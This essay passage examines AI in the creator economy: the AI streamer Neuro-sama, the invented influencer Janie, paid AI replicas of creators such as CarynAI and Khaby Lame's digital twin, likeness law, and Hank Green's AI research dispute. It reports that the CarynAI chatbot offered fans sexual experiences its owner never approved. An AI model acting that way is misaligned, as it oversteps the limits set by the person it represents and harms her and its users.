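Neuro-sama is a harder case for this argument. It looks like a VTuber, but a language model produces what it says, and everyone involved knows it is an AI. In January 2026 it became the most subscribed streamer on Twitch, with more than 160,000 active subscribers compared with about 74,000 for the leading human, Jynxzi, according to TechRadar's *Twitch's most subscribed streamer is not human*.

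Jynxzi was back in first place by 26 January (Horetski, 2026, *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987's AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer*). Neuro-sama had set its record during a Hype Train, a Twitch event that viewers keep going by buying subscriptions, including gifts for other people, so not all of its 160,000 subscribers necessarily chose to pay. A human is also involved, since the AI broadcasts on the channel of its maker, vedal987, whom Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) describes as a programmer and streamer. Even so, an openly artificial performer has kept a large audience and earned a lot of money from it.

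Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, surveyed 334 fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama and interviewed 12. The fans liked its unpredictability and became loyal through emotional moments shared with the rest of the audience. When they called it authentic, they meant that its personality stayed consistent. Many paid for the chance to influence what happened next in the stream. Ye and colleagues recruited largely through fan groups, and over half of those surveyed watched almost daily, so the findings cover devoted fans but not people who tried the stream and left.

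Neuro-sama's fans get replies in real time and the company of other fans, which may be a good part of what people enjoy in human streamers too. If so, the presence argument overstates how much of the pleasure of a live broadcast requires a person. But Neuro-sama never replaced anyone, and its fans chose an AI from the start. Their enjoyment doesn't show that an audience that chose a human creator would accept an AI in that person's place.

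### Creators who never show their face

Many human creators never show their faces. Some narrate history over maps, and others film only their hands restoring a clock. Viewers of these "faceless" channels seem content with a voice, a way of thinking or a pair of hands, though the liveness experiments suggest they would feel a little closer to someone they could see.

These channels now have trouble proving that they involve a person. In January 2026 YouTube removed 16 channels in a campaign against "AI slop", low-effort material mass-produced with AI. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that the 16 had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. According to Constantin, YouTube's recommendation system now favours hosts who appear on camera, and faceless creators who make everything themselves complain that it penalises them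 too. YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate how much a video felt like AI slop on a five-point scale.

The removals weaken the presence argument in one respect, because YouTube ended these channels while they still had audiences. Their billions of views could have come from people who barely noticed what they were watching, and Shi and colleagues showed how volume can make up for a weak response. But if the lack of a person had ruined the videos for everyone, the channels would not have drawn so many views.

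Even AI assistance can remove most of the person from some faceless channels. When a faceless essayist has AI write the script, viewers lose nearly all their contact with the essayist, although no likeness has changed.

### Janie goes to Alabama

*Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* (Moore, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, explains how Olivia Moore used AI to invent Janie, a nineteen-year-old redhead, with half an hour's work a day and $100 in AI credits. In August 2026, Janie posted about going through sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama, an annual event with a large following on TikTok. Her first video drew almost 100,000 views, and about three in ten commenters said she was AI. Within days viewers had agreed that she was, after noticing that her dresser had three drawers in one video and four in another.

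They kept watching anyway. By Moore's account they became more engaged, criticising the plot and the prompts, and Moore began writing jokes for an audience that knew the secret. One viewer wrote, "I was more invested in this than any real life influencer."

Moore asks whether it matters that Janie wasn't real, and suggests that at first glance it may not. Most people who follow the recruitment will never meet the real students either, so they know both Janie and the students only through a screen. Invented characters also let people reach an audience without the money, skills or looks that traditional media reward. A shy person with a good story could tell it through a character like Janie, and it's hard to see whom that would harm if viewers knew the character was invented.

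a16z has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It makes its money by investing in technology companies, and its investments include ElevenLabs, whose software supplied some of Janie's sound effects. But Moore doesn't fully endorse the conclusion. The essay concedes that we value creative work partly for the thought, effort and care that we believe went into it, and that hiding AI "violates an implied social contract". Moore would happily buy a reproduction of a painting, though not while expecting the original.

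Janie is weak evidence. She lasted about a week, gained 1,300 followers and asked nobody for money, and the kind of bond that sustains a creator's income takes much longer to form. A large part of the fun was exposing her, which could only happen once. Still, some of her audience seems to have become curious about the person behind her. Moore posted a final video as herself, explaining who had made Janie and why. Some viewers found the project creepy, but most of the responses were friendly, and several people asked Moore to start a channel.

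### Would scarcity raise the price of a person?

Many people in the creator business expect human creators to command higher prices as synthetic media fills feeds and real people become rarer. Digiday's *After an oversaturation of AI-generated content* quotes several of them on the new demand for human "messiness", including a talent manager whose clients no longer ask creators to iron their shirts or clear the dishes from the sink. It also reports that the agency Billion Dollar Boy found that 26% of consumers prefer AI-generated creator content to traditional creator content, down from 60% in 2023. The agency sells campaigns with creators, and its finding doesn't show that prices for human creators have risen.

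The argument is incomplete because AI adds videos without reducing the hours human creators can offer, so only their share of the feed falls. Their price will rise only if viewers specifically want a person and can recognise one. Rough-looking video won't help viewers do that for long, since AI can generate it as easily as polished video. When a commenter remarked on how clear Janie's video was, Moore lowered the resolution of the next one to make it look more like it was filmed on a teenager's phone. If viewers can't tell who is real, they have no reason to pay a real person more, even though a person's videos cost more to make than AI videos.

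The best evidence so far suggests lower prices, at least for pictures. Kim, Jin and Lee studied artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, who did not adopt AI as a primary tool (abstract in Lewis, 2026, in *Selling Advice*). After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrations attracted fewer bookmarks and illustrators posted less. Those who drew characters popular with AI users cut back the most. Human illustration had presumably become a smaller share of the site, but this did not make viewers keener on it. Still, people may visit Pixiv more for the pictures than for the artists, so a creator with a devoted following might do better.

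Direct survey questions about money provide more encouraging but weaker evidence. In the student survey by Sultana and colleagues, 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work, but they didn't have to spend anything. Epidemic Sound's survey found that live streaming had grown as a source of revenue. This finding concerns real income, but it could mean either that viewers will pay extra for someone who is there or that advertising has become less lucrative.

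Creators who sell both their own time and an AI clone's could provide better evidence. The streamer in Deloitte's example charged more for her own time than for her clone's. That gap alone proves little, because her hours are limited and the clone's conversation may be worse. But if the gap widened across many such creators as their clones improved, worse conversation couldn't be the reason, and fans would seem to be paying for the person. A platform could run a cleaner test by giving some subscribers a monthly session with the creator and others a session with the replica, telling each group which it was getting, and counting how many renewed. Sponsors may already have useful figures, since some now forbid any use of AI in the work they commission. If they pay more per viewer for that work than for similar work without the ban, they are paying extra for human presence.

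## Should creators clone their own face and voice?

Creators who don't use AI can speak to only so many people, in the languages they know, while they are awake and well. An AI replica can get around those limits by presenting videos the creator never filmed, hosting a livestream, or chatting with fans in the creator's name. Several well-known people have tried one since 2023. A few made a lot of money very quickly, but a surprising number of the projects have already closed or stalled.

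### More work from the same hours

The simplest argument for a replica is that it can work when its owner can't. In 2023 Caryn Marjorie, an influencer with a large Snapchat following, released CarynAI, a chatbot that talked to fans as her for a dollar a minute. Fans spent $70,000 on it in the first week, according to The Conversation. That is nearly 1,170 hours of conversation, about seven times the number of hours in a week. Katie Price, a British model and television personality, made the same point to CNN about her own AI replica: "Obviously, I sleep, whereas she doesn't go to sleep; she's available."

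The most impressive sales figures come from China, where merchants like digital presenters because they cost less than people and can stream all day (Asia News Network, *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce*, 2025). On 15 June 2025, an avatar of Luo Yonghao, a smartphone entrepreneur turned livestream salesman, hosted a shopping broadcast on Baidu for more than six hours. TechNode (2025) reported over 13 million views and sales of 55 million yuan, or about $7.7 million. The avatar reportedly sold more in several product categories than Luo himself had in his live debut that May.

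Luo's fame probably accounted for much of his avatar's sales. UBC's *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025) describes a fashion retailer on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site, that introduced AI presenters not known to be copies of anyone famous. Researchers compared sales of 328 products before and after the change, including 72 that the AI presenters had promoted. The AI presenters did worse than human streamers and barely better than no streamer at all. Luo's avatar also had the advantage of novelty, but one evening's broadcast can't show how much that added to sales.

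Critics reply with the presence argument, that an hour with the replica isn't an hour with the creator. A defender can say that a fan who chats with CarynAI at three in the morning loses nothing, since Marjorie was never going to answer, and that seems right for that one conversation. But a message from a creator used to mean that she had noticed the fan, and it means less once software sends most of the messages in her name. Fans who never wanted the replica also lose a little, because they can no longer be sure who wrote back.

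### What friends made of each other's clones

In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) studied both people being cloned and people talking to clones. They interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight imagined uses for a clone, such as commenting on friends' posts or turning down invitations. Fourteen of the participants considered being cloned. Six of those fourteen then each recruited three friends and provided 100 of their own messages, which the researchers used to build a chatbot of each person. The friends talked to the chatbot for five minutes, knowing it was AI, and the six participants later read the transcripts.

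Ten of the fourteen liked the idea of delegating some of their socialising. Six of the eighteen friends said they would be displeased if someone did this to them, and one thought it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. They complained that the clone saved effort for its owner but not for them. Others found the chatbot a quick way to learn about someone. Several participants also expected that just knowing clones existed would make them warier of everyone online.

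Friends who knew the owner less well were more inclined to let the clone shape their opinion of the owner. Friends also said they would usually not mention a clone's blunder unless it was serious and the friendship was close. If viewers behave the same way, newcomers who meet the clone first may judge the creator by it, and those it puts off will leave without complaining. Some owners expected to start behaving more like their clones, partly to seem consistent.

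These were small interview studies with ordinary users, mostly about hypothetical situations, and Liu and colleagues left out YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The objection about effort may also be weaker for creators. Friends expect each other to make roughly equal effort, but few fans expect a creator with a million followers to match theirs.

### Other languages, illness and privacy

Dubbing is probably the easiest use to defend, because the creator performed the original and viewers who don't speak its language would otherwise get subtitles or nothing. In Digiday's *The Rundown*, influencer marketing strategist Aleksei Poliakov named multilingual campaigns as one of the few places where clones make sense. Creators who can't check the translation themselves can pay a bilingual editor to do it, as book publishers do.

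The most sympathetic cases involve illness or disability. The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his ability to speak and sing after a stroke in 2013. In 2024 he released a new song, made by using software to turn another singer's vocal into Travis's voice. It's hard to see who would be better off if he hadn't released it. A creator with a chronic illness might likewise use a voice clone on bad days to keep an income that depends on regular uploads. But sponsors who know about the clone may stop accepting illness as a reason for a late video. A contract clause could prevent that, but creators who are ill and short of money are in a weak position to insist on one.

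The privacy argument is weaker. Generated video would help a creator with a stalker by showing her in an invented studio instead of her own flat, but it would still show her face. An animated VTuber character would hide much more. A chatbot replica could make things worse, since it holds a lot of information about its owner and anyone can talk to it. One of Liu's participants worried about encouraging "stalker tendencies", and another about people using a clone to learn how to manipulate its owner. Most of the others weren't concerned, but they assumed they could control what information the clone had.

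### Words the creator never approved

Marjorie had expected CarynAI to talk to her fans much as she would. The Conversation reports that users instead became increasingly sexually aggressive and that the chatbot offered them sexual experiences she had not planned. She later described many of the chat logs as "so scary that I wouldn't even want to talk about it". She shut the project down less than eight months after its launch.

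Marjorie had already lost control of the chatbot once. It stopped working in October 2023, shortly after police arrested the founder of the company that ran it, as 404 Media found when it tested the service. Marjorie ended her relationship with the company and promised to carry on without it. A creator who rents a replica depends on the supplier's servers and, in this case, on its founder being free to run the company.

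A defender could fairly blame an early product and an unstable supplier. Later services give creators more control. The one Price uses lets creators choose from four levels of explicitness for their avatars, and she chose the second, which allows sexualised chat and topless images but not full nudity. Choosing a level is much better than discovering the sexual content in the logs, but Price has approved only a type of conversation, not each sentence, and somebody has to deal with the sentences that go wrong. Liu's participants said they would take the blame for a clone's mistakes and put things right with the friend in person, which a creator can't do for thousands of strangers.

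A more cautious design limits what the replica does. In March 2026, NBCUniversal (2026) announced an avatar of Andy Cohen, the host and producer who is Bravo's public face, to guide viewers through clips from the channel's reality shows. The avatar is now available in the Peacock app, where it provides commentary, background and recaps, according to Kimont in *Your Bravoverse*. An avatar that discusses old episodes of *The Real Housewives* has fewer chances to say something that alarms the person it depicts than one that flirts with users in private.

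Cohen said he loved his "AI guy" because "you can tell he's AI", which he thought important. Fans were less keen, and the headline of The Daily Dot's *Peacock is launching an AI Andy Cohen on its app* summed up their response as "no thanks". NBCUniversal went ahead anyway, so the launch doesn't show that fans changed their minds. AdExchanger's *NBCUniversal Is Launching An AI Version Of Andy Cohen* reported that, besides giving recaps, the avatar might mention brands if marketers pay for it. Viewers could then hear a recommendation in Cohen's voice for something he had never tried.

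### Paying for the company of software

CarynAI and Price's avatar sell affection, or something close to it. Critics object that a fan who pays by the minute for a loving conversation is paying for feelings that nobody has, and that the person being imitated doesn't know the conversation is happening. The operator also earns more the longer a lonely customer keeps talking.

Defenders point out that these customers are adults who know they are talking to software. Chats with humans aren't always more honest. Some stars of the subscription site OnlyFans pay agency staff to write to subscribers in their name, and a subscriber who believes the star is typing is worse informed than one who knowingly pays for a bot. Neuro-sama's fans also enjoy an AI's company while knowing what it is.

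The weak point of this defence is that knowing something is AI may not cancel the effect of a familiar face. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on customer service avatars. Whether AI or a human was controlling the avatar, people found it more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it looked like a celebrity, and they reacted less badly to its mistakes. The likeness did not improve the service. People can therefore trust a replica more than its software warrants, which is fairly harmless when they want a refund but more worrying when they want advice about their marriage.

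It isn't clear how many fans want an AI replica's company for long. Vicky Waldrip, known on TikTok as Whoa Vicky, released a replica in 2025 that fans could call or message. Her spokesperson later told Digiday that it was "discontinued", and Digiday reports no reason. Meta also dropped the celebrity faces from a set of chatbots it launched in 2023. According to TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows*, the chatbot Bru stayed available for a time, with an AI-generated man in a football jersey replacing Tom Brady. Meta then launched AI Studio, which lets creators build avatars of themselves to answer fans' common questions.

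### Khaby Lame's $975 million

The largest reported deal for a replica involves Khaby Lame, a comedian who silently mocks overcomplicated "life hacks". He has more than 160 million followers on TikTok, the most of any creator. In January 2026 he agreed to sell his company, Step Distinctive, to Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong printing firm. Fortune (2026), citing a filing with the US financial regulator, valued the deal at $975 million.

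The $975 million was the value on paper of 75 million new shares in Rich Sparkle, not a sum anyone paid, as Techpoint Africa explained. That works out at $13 a share. In return, Rich Sparkle would get exclusive worldwide rights to Khaby Lame's brand for 36 months. It planned to build an "AI Digital Twin" from his face, voice and behaviour that could livestream and sell products, according to Complex's *Khaby Lame’s $975M TikTok AI Twin Deal Raises New Red Flags*. Rich Sparkle's own press release, *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company* (2026), called the purchase complete on 11 January and suggested that annual sales could reach $4 billion.

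TheWrap reported that spring, in *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out*, that the deal was incomplete. According to a 31 March filing, it still depended on an investigation of the business and the stock exchange's approval. Rich Sparkle's shares had climbed to $150 in the days after the announcement, then fallen to $8.52. At that price, TheWrap valued the whole company at $124 million, which implies fewer than 15 million shares. The 75 million shares promised in exchange for Lame's company had evidently not been issued, and no filing showed that his side had received any.

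Some of the people TheWrap interviewed suspected a scheme to inflate the share price and sell, though two of them doubted that Lame had known about it. Neither Lame nor Rich Sparkle responded to TheWrap's questions. He removed the company's stock symbol from his profiles, and Digiday found in June that he was still saying nothing about the deal. In July he became global ambassador for Holafly, which sells mobile data plans to travellers, according to 24matins' *Khaby Lame, le créateur TikTok le plus suivi au monde* (2026). Rich Sparkle's exclusive rights were to include brand endorsements, so either those rights had never taken effect or the company had some part in the Holafly deal.

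The share price fell before Lame's fans had a replica to accept or reject, so it is weak evidence about AI replicas, although many people have taken the collapse as a verdict on them. The case better supports the objection about contracts. Had the deal closed on its original terms, another company would have decided for three years what Lame's face was used to sell, and his pay would have depended on that company's shares. Edward Klaris, a lawyer whom TheWrap interviewed, advised creators to ask for guaranteed payments and minimum royalties. A careful creator could also license single uses, keep a veto over scripts and set an end date, so the objection applies more to bad contracts than to replicas themselves. Smaller creators still have reason to be nervous if the most-followed person on TikTok could end up with a contract like this.

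### Experiments on replicas of known people

Researchers could test directly how much audiences mind replicas by having a creator with an existing following and that creator's replica deliver the same words, then telling only some viewers which one they are watching. Hardly anyone seems to have done this. Most experiments concern labelled posts or invented influencers, and the studies that use replicas of famous people generally compare them with other avatars.

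In the closest test, Choudhury (2024) trained an AI on a chief executive's past communications and asked the firm's employees to tell its answers from the real ones. They identified the AI's answers correctly 59% of the time, a little better than chance. They found answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whether or not it had. A second study, using chief executives' public statements and a general audience, found the same drop in perceived helpfulness for answers labelled as AI.

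This suggests that fans often wouldn't notice if a creator's replica wrote text, and that people think less of a message because they believe AI was involved. If fans know that a replica exists, they will sometimes suspect it of writing messages that the creator typed, and think less of those too. The drop could be larger for a creator than for a chief executive, because employees want useful answers while fans often want attention. The study also used only text, and people may be better at noticing something wrong with a face they have watched for years.

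In *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase*, Qi, Wang and Tang (2026) compared replicas of celebrities and experts with realistic invented people in product recommendations. The replicas inspired more emotional trust when the software was intelligent, but the invented people did better when it was not. Viewers may forgive a clumsy invented person more easily than a clumsy copy of someone they like. If so, a creator would be wise to wait until the replica is good, even if a competitor has already launched a bad one.

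### Does an official replica keep out the fakes?

Creators who dislike AI copies may still decide to make their own because they expect somebody to copy them anyway. In June 2026 the YouTuber Tana Mongeau saw a promotional video from Miso Labs, a company that makes AI voices, and posted, "Why is this like my voice. Help." The company has not confirmed that it copied her. But its co-founder had previously boasted of cloning any voice from ten seconds of audio. The co-founder had also confirmed that another of the company's voices was modelled on a real person, adding, "Pls don't sue us." Digiday says creators must choose between embracing AI copies and risking lookalikes that take attention and deals away from them.

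An official replica gives a creator some control. The musician Holly Herndon, who made a voice clone called Holly+ around 2021, told Scientific American that her models sound unique because she makes the training data herself. POP.STORE and Napster, which sell replicas to creators, both told Digiday that they delete a replica entirely when its owner asks. Gautam Goswami, who runs POP.STORE, contrasts this with giving your face to Meta, which he says can never forget it. Goswami has a commercial interest in that comparison, and creators have no easy way to check either claim.

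None of this stops other people from copying a creator's face and voice. In 2023 scammers ran a TikTok advertisement in which a fake MrBeast, one of YouTube's biggest stars, offered iPhones for two dollars. An official AI MrBeast would not have stopped them, because the scam works on people who don't check. It might even have helped them, because once an official replica exists, fans can no longer dismiss every AI video of the creator as fake and have to work out which ones are authorised. Keeping the official replica in one place, as Peacock does with Cohen's, would reduce the confusion, at least for fans who know where to look.

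Listeners can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested this with commercial clones of more than 200 speakers, made with ElevenLabs. The company's technology was also used to make a robocall that imitated President Biden.

Finding the copies is therefore mostly a job for software. YouTube opened its likeness detection system to creators in its Partner Program in October 2025. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube then searches uploads for that face and lists possible matches, some of which are the creator's own real footage. The creator can ask for a video's removal, but YouTube can refuse, since the video may be a parody. At launch the system looked for faces but not voices, and it covers only YouTube, so it would not have helped Mongeau, who was complaining about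 a voice in a video on X.

### Rights over a face and a voice

In the United States, a creator's legal right to have a copy of their face or voice removed depends heavily on the state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a property right in their voice as well as their name and likeness, and it covers imitations. It also lets people sue the maker of a tool if its main purpose is producing unauthorised copies of particular people. A company whose software clones any voice could argue that this isn't its main purpose because most of its customers clone their own.

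The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar nationwide right and a system for sending takedown notices to platforms. It would also limit licences for a living adult's replica to ten years and require them to describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. Lame's 36-month term would fall well within the ten-year limit. California law already makes some vague replica clauses in employment and service contracts unenforceable if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate them.

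In June 2026 American creators were still looking for substitutes for a national law on voice and likeness. Frank Poe, a lawyer who represents creators, told Digiday that they might have to trademark themselves. Taylor Swift has applied to register "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", and Matthew McConaughey has applied for "alright, alright, alright" and two clips of himself. Such trademarks offer narrow protection, since a clone can say something else. Creators who sue an AI company may also have to prove damages and show that it knowingly trained its model on their work, which means forcing it to reveal its data in court. An official replica could make damages a little easier to prove, because a creator who already licenses one can show what the use was worth.

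Denmark's government proposed a broader right in June 2025. It would amend copyright law so that anyone, famous or not, could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice and seek compensation, with exceptions for parody and satire. Goswami told Digiday that people in the Nordic countries own their likeness, which overstated what Denmark had proposed. A Danish right would be hard to enforce against an anonymous scammer abroad, but more useful against a platform with offices in Europe.

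### Pressure on others to follow

The last objection is that replicas may put pressure on creators who don't want to use them. If competitors use replicas to post every day in six languages, a person who films one video a week may feel obliged to do the same. The Chinese viewing records give some reason to think that everyone could end up doing more work for no more views, because creators who adopted the platform's AI tool posted more but got about the same total views. Established creators might gain more from the extra work, but they too are competing for a limited number of viewing hours.

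Defenders can reply that cheaper cameras and editing software also put pressure on people, and that few creators would want to give them up. Replicas could also help creators who are behind, such as a Portuguese-speaking teacher who can't afford a dubbing studio. The comparison with cameras and software works well for dubbing but is less convincing for chatbots, because chatbots, unlike cameras, speak to people on the creator's behalf.

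So far the pressure seems moderate. Poliakov expects clones to become more visible over the next year or two but to remain a specialist tool, because brands still have too many unanswered questions about trust, rights and approval. Justin Miclat, whose company manages livestreamers, told TheWrap that AI had made work behind the scenes more efficient without replacing the streamers. He has an interest in saying so because his business depends on human talent, but he would also be among the first to notice if sponsors began asking for replicas instead.

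## AI behind the creator's own words

Most creators who use AI don't clone themselves. They appear on camera as usual, but use AI beforehand to help with the reading, the argument or the wording. Nothing on screen is synthetic, so viewers have to take the creator's word for what the AI did or guess from how the creator talks. In the summer of 2026, Hank Green's fans guessed that he had used AI for his script. They may have been wrong, but the answer they got still upset many of them.

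### The Hank Green dispute

The controversy began on 22 July, when Green posted a video about stars with a graphic that looked AI-generated and contained incorrect arithmetic. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) reports that he apologised, said he had been in a rush and had found the image online, and cut that part of the video. On 29 July he posted an episode of his series *Ask Hank Anything* with another creator, SoupyTime. Pearl (2026), in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, quotes the line that caught people's attention: "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback". Green then explained that a word is a human invention.

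When a user corrects a chatbot, it often thanks them for their pushback. Hank's video included the same kind of thanks in a cutaway to "future Hank", where nobody on screen was arguing with him, and many viewers concluded that he had pasted a chatbot's reply into his script and read it out without noticing. Their conclusion was plausible because a Canadian lawmaker had apparently done much the same a few days earlier.

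Green denied it on X, saying the line was an ad-lib meant for SoupyTime, but he acknowledged using a chatbot's notes and agreed that the video had an "AI feel". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m mortified’* that Green had researched the video with ChatGPT while "under a ton of pressure". The explanation was poorly received, and he deleted it.

He then wrote a much longer apology on Reddit. He still denied that AI had written the line, but said he had been "relying too heavily on AI as a research aid". ChatGPT quickly found him papers he hadn't known existed, but he thought this had harmed his work because it left him less freedom to find his own way into a topic. He also described the dopamine he got from doing more and more with ChatGPT, and said that neither his wife nor his brother John thought his use of it was healthy.

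Pearl reported that Green would update his personal channel less often, while Rogelberg reported that Green would pause it. Both reported that he was pausing two online puzzle games. On 7 August, Green set out a personal AI policy on Vlogbrothers, the channel he shares with John. Under the policy, AI would never be a source for his videos, write his scripts or come up with his theses.

Some later accounts treat the suspicion as fact. UTS (2026), an Australian university, told readers that Green had left AI phrasing in a script and accidentally read it out, which nobody has established. Randolph, in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* (*Scientific American*), says the line wasn't a chatbot's work, but relies on Green's word for this. Green's word carries some weight because he admitted so much else, but he also wrote that he had been moving so fast that "my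 own process isn't actually clear to me", so he may not be sure where his sentences came from. A few sites have called the affair an impersonation, although nobody copied his face or voice.

Many fans were supportive, but others objected. One called the affair "disgusting", and another wrote that the community the brothers had built over 20 years would probably never accept AI, whether or not it had valid uses. That objection doesn't depend on the quality of Green's videos. He had often criticised AI in public, and the brothers' videos are supposed to represent them as people. His admission also revived an old complaint about a tone-deaf video on knitting from SciShow, one of his company's channels. Most fans had blamed human error, but some now asked whether AI had written the video, which Green denied.

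### Three positions on AI assistance

Randolph found that science communicators were much warier of letting AI write for the public than of using it for research. The communicators disagreed about how far to go in using AI. The wider argument about Green has produced at least three positions.

One view is that creators should disclose AI wherever they use it. Trusting News, which advises journalists on earning trust, responded to the Green dispute by urging people who make content with AI to say so in their everyday work. It said they should name the tools, explain what the tools did and describe how they checked the results. Green's company, Complexly, had had an AI policy since 2023, but he linked to it only after the complaints. In WNYC's *Your Personal AI Policy*, Marina Bolotnikova of Vox concluded from the dispute that everyone needs their own AI policy. Trusting News's advice implies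 that the audience also needs to see it.

In a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 people, 93.8% hoped journalists would disclose their use of AI, as Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) note in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* Asking for more information in a survey takes little effort, so this figure may overstate how much readers care about disclosure.

The second position is that only the result matters. Nobody prominent seems to have defended it outright in Green's case, but YouTube's labelling rule comes close. *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* requires creators to disclose realistic content and meaningful changes, but not minor or unrealistic edits. An AI-written script read by a real person doesn't alter the footage, so creators needn't disclose it under that rule. The best argument for this position is that people watch a science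 video for a clear and accurate explanation, so viewers are better off if ChatGPT finds a paper that Green would have missed. *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (Axios, 2026) quotes Matthew Zeitlin of Heatmap, who observed that Green was getting exactly the productivity gain that AI companies promise. On this view, Green owed viewers an apology for the faulty star graphic but not for using AI in the research.

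The third position is that creators may use AI to help with their writing but not to generate it. Green held this view well before the dispute, when he told Digiday that any words by ChatGPT in a script would be "a failure of the policy". In *My Blog AI Policy*, Boykis says she writes all her own posts but uses AI for minor rewording, which she considers "similar to spellcheck". The YouTuber behind Veronica Explains is stricter. Her *So-called "AI" disclosure* rules out using language models in scriptwriting at all. She also publishes a list of the machine-learning tools she does use, which satisfies the first position too.

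### Spelling checkers, search engines, researchers and ghostwriters

All three positions look reasonable until we compare AI with the help that creators already accept.

Spelling checkers are a difficult case for anyone who wants creators to disclose every use of AI. Fang and colleagues disclose in their own paper that they used Grammarly to check their grammar. That suits an academic paper about disclosure, but a YouTuber who added a similar notice to every caption would bury the information that viewers care about. Boykis's comparison has a different problem. A misspelt word usually has one correct spelling, while a sentence has many acceptable wordings, and choosing among them is a large part of writing. A creator who accepts enough small suggestions could end up with a script in someone else's style without asking for a draft.

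Nobody expects creators to disclose that they used a search engine. But search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, so a strict duty to disclose AI use would cover almost every researched video. The rule could exempt tools that only find information. Kanta Dihal, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, told Randolph that keeping up with new research at a human pace is almost impossible, and she welcomed help with filtering it. But ChatGPT can find a paper, summarise it and suggest why it matters in one reply, so the exemption would have to depend on how the creator uses the tool, which only the creator knows.

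The strongest argument for tolerating what Green did is that television presenters also use researchers, and lose no respect when they credit them. A good researcher can also decide what a presenter notices, and may hand over a memo with the argument already worked out. But presenters can ask their researchers what they left out and why, and a researcher who makes mistakes may lose the job. Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist who makes science videos, told Randolph that she prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her field, partly because it builds a community.

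This comparison also shows a weakness in the third position. Green says he kept to his rule about ChatGPT's words, but he concluded that the research had made his work worse. The new policy therefore covers theses as well as scripts. This change is sensible because a creator can write every word of a script and still take the whole argument from a chatbot.

Ghostwriting is the hardest case for people who judge only the result, because they have no reason to object to a well-written AI apology. Supporters of the third position can easily reject the apology, but they have to explain why a minister may read a speech written by an aide. Audiences expect ministers to use speechwriters, but they don't expect it of someone who has talked to them as himself for nearly 20 years.

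The result is probably the right test for a sink tutorial but a poor one for a channel people watch for one person's judgement. For that kind of channel, Green's amended rule seems about right, as long as the creator also says plainly what the AI did. Joe Hanson, who presents the PBS science series *Be Smart* and has used AI to get through complex topics, doubts that any universal rule exists. He told Randolph that creators should be honest with their audience and let its reaction decide. That is good advice for a creator who asks first, but Green published the videos before he heard his audience's reaction.

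### Personal voice

A writer's personal voice is the set of habits, such as favourite words, sentence rhythms, jokes and ways of approaching a subject, that would let regular readers recognise the writer without seeing a name. It is separate from the sound of the writer's speech, so a creator who reads an AI script in their natural speaking voice can still lose most of their personal voice.

Critics say that relying on AI makes people sound alike. They could mean that AI-written scripts resemble each other, or that people who use chatbots a lot begin to sound like them even when writing their own words. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language software at Carnegie Mellon University, told Randolph that she has seen the second happen in academia, and calls it the "homogenization of language". She says that what people say is authentically theirs, but their use of AI has influenced how they say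 it.

If she is right, Green and his critics could both be partly right. He may have ad-libbed the line using a phrase he picked up from months of conversations with ChatGPT. But people said they appreciated pushback in meetings long before chatbots existed, so we can't tell from one phrase where he got it. Pajiba critic Kayleigh Donaldson wrote that fans quickly noticed a change in his tone and vocabulary. A broad change would be better evidence than four words, though people who know about the AI can easily come to believe they had noticed a change earlier. Nearly 20 years of Green's videos are available, so a researcher could compare the transcripts to see whether his language changed.

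Experiments have so far produced more evidence about AI's effect on ideas than on phrasing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. The ideas made individual stories more creative but also made the stories more like each other. The same could happen on YouTube if many history channels ask one model for an angle on the fall of Constantinople.

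AI doesn't always narrow the range of ideas, however. When people in another experiment saw many AI-generated ideas before offering their own, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. The effect may depend largely on whether people adopt the model's suggestions or react against them. YouTubers were also copying each other's openings and thumbnails long before chatbots, so AI isn't the only cause of sameness.

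Kurzgesagt, a popular channel of animated science videos, raises a different concern. Kottke (2026), in *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation*, quotes its response to people who upload look-alike videos made with AI. Kurzgesagt argues that beginners can recognize good work before they can make it, and that they improve by getting through that painful stage. Someone who lets AI do the work from the start may never develop a voice of their own. This is plausible, but Kurzgesagt offers no evidence beyond its own experience and has an obvious interest in discouraging imitators. The argument also applies less to Green, who had found his voice many years before ChatGPT.

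### The same story with a different author

Green's fans knew him and his views on AI, and had several reasons to be annoyed. Experiments with unknown writers can isolate what researchers call the disclosure penalty, the fall in people's opinion of the same work when they learn that AI was involved.

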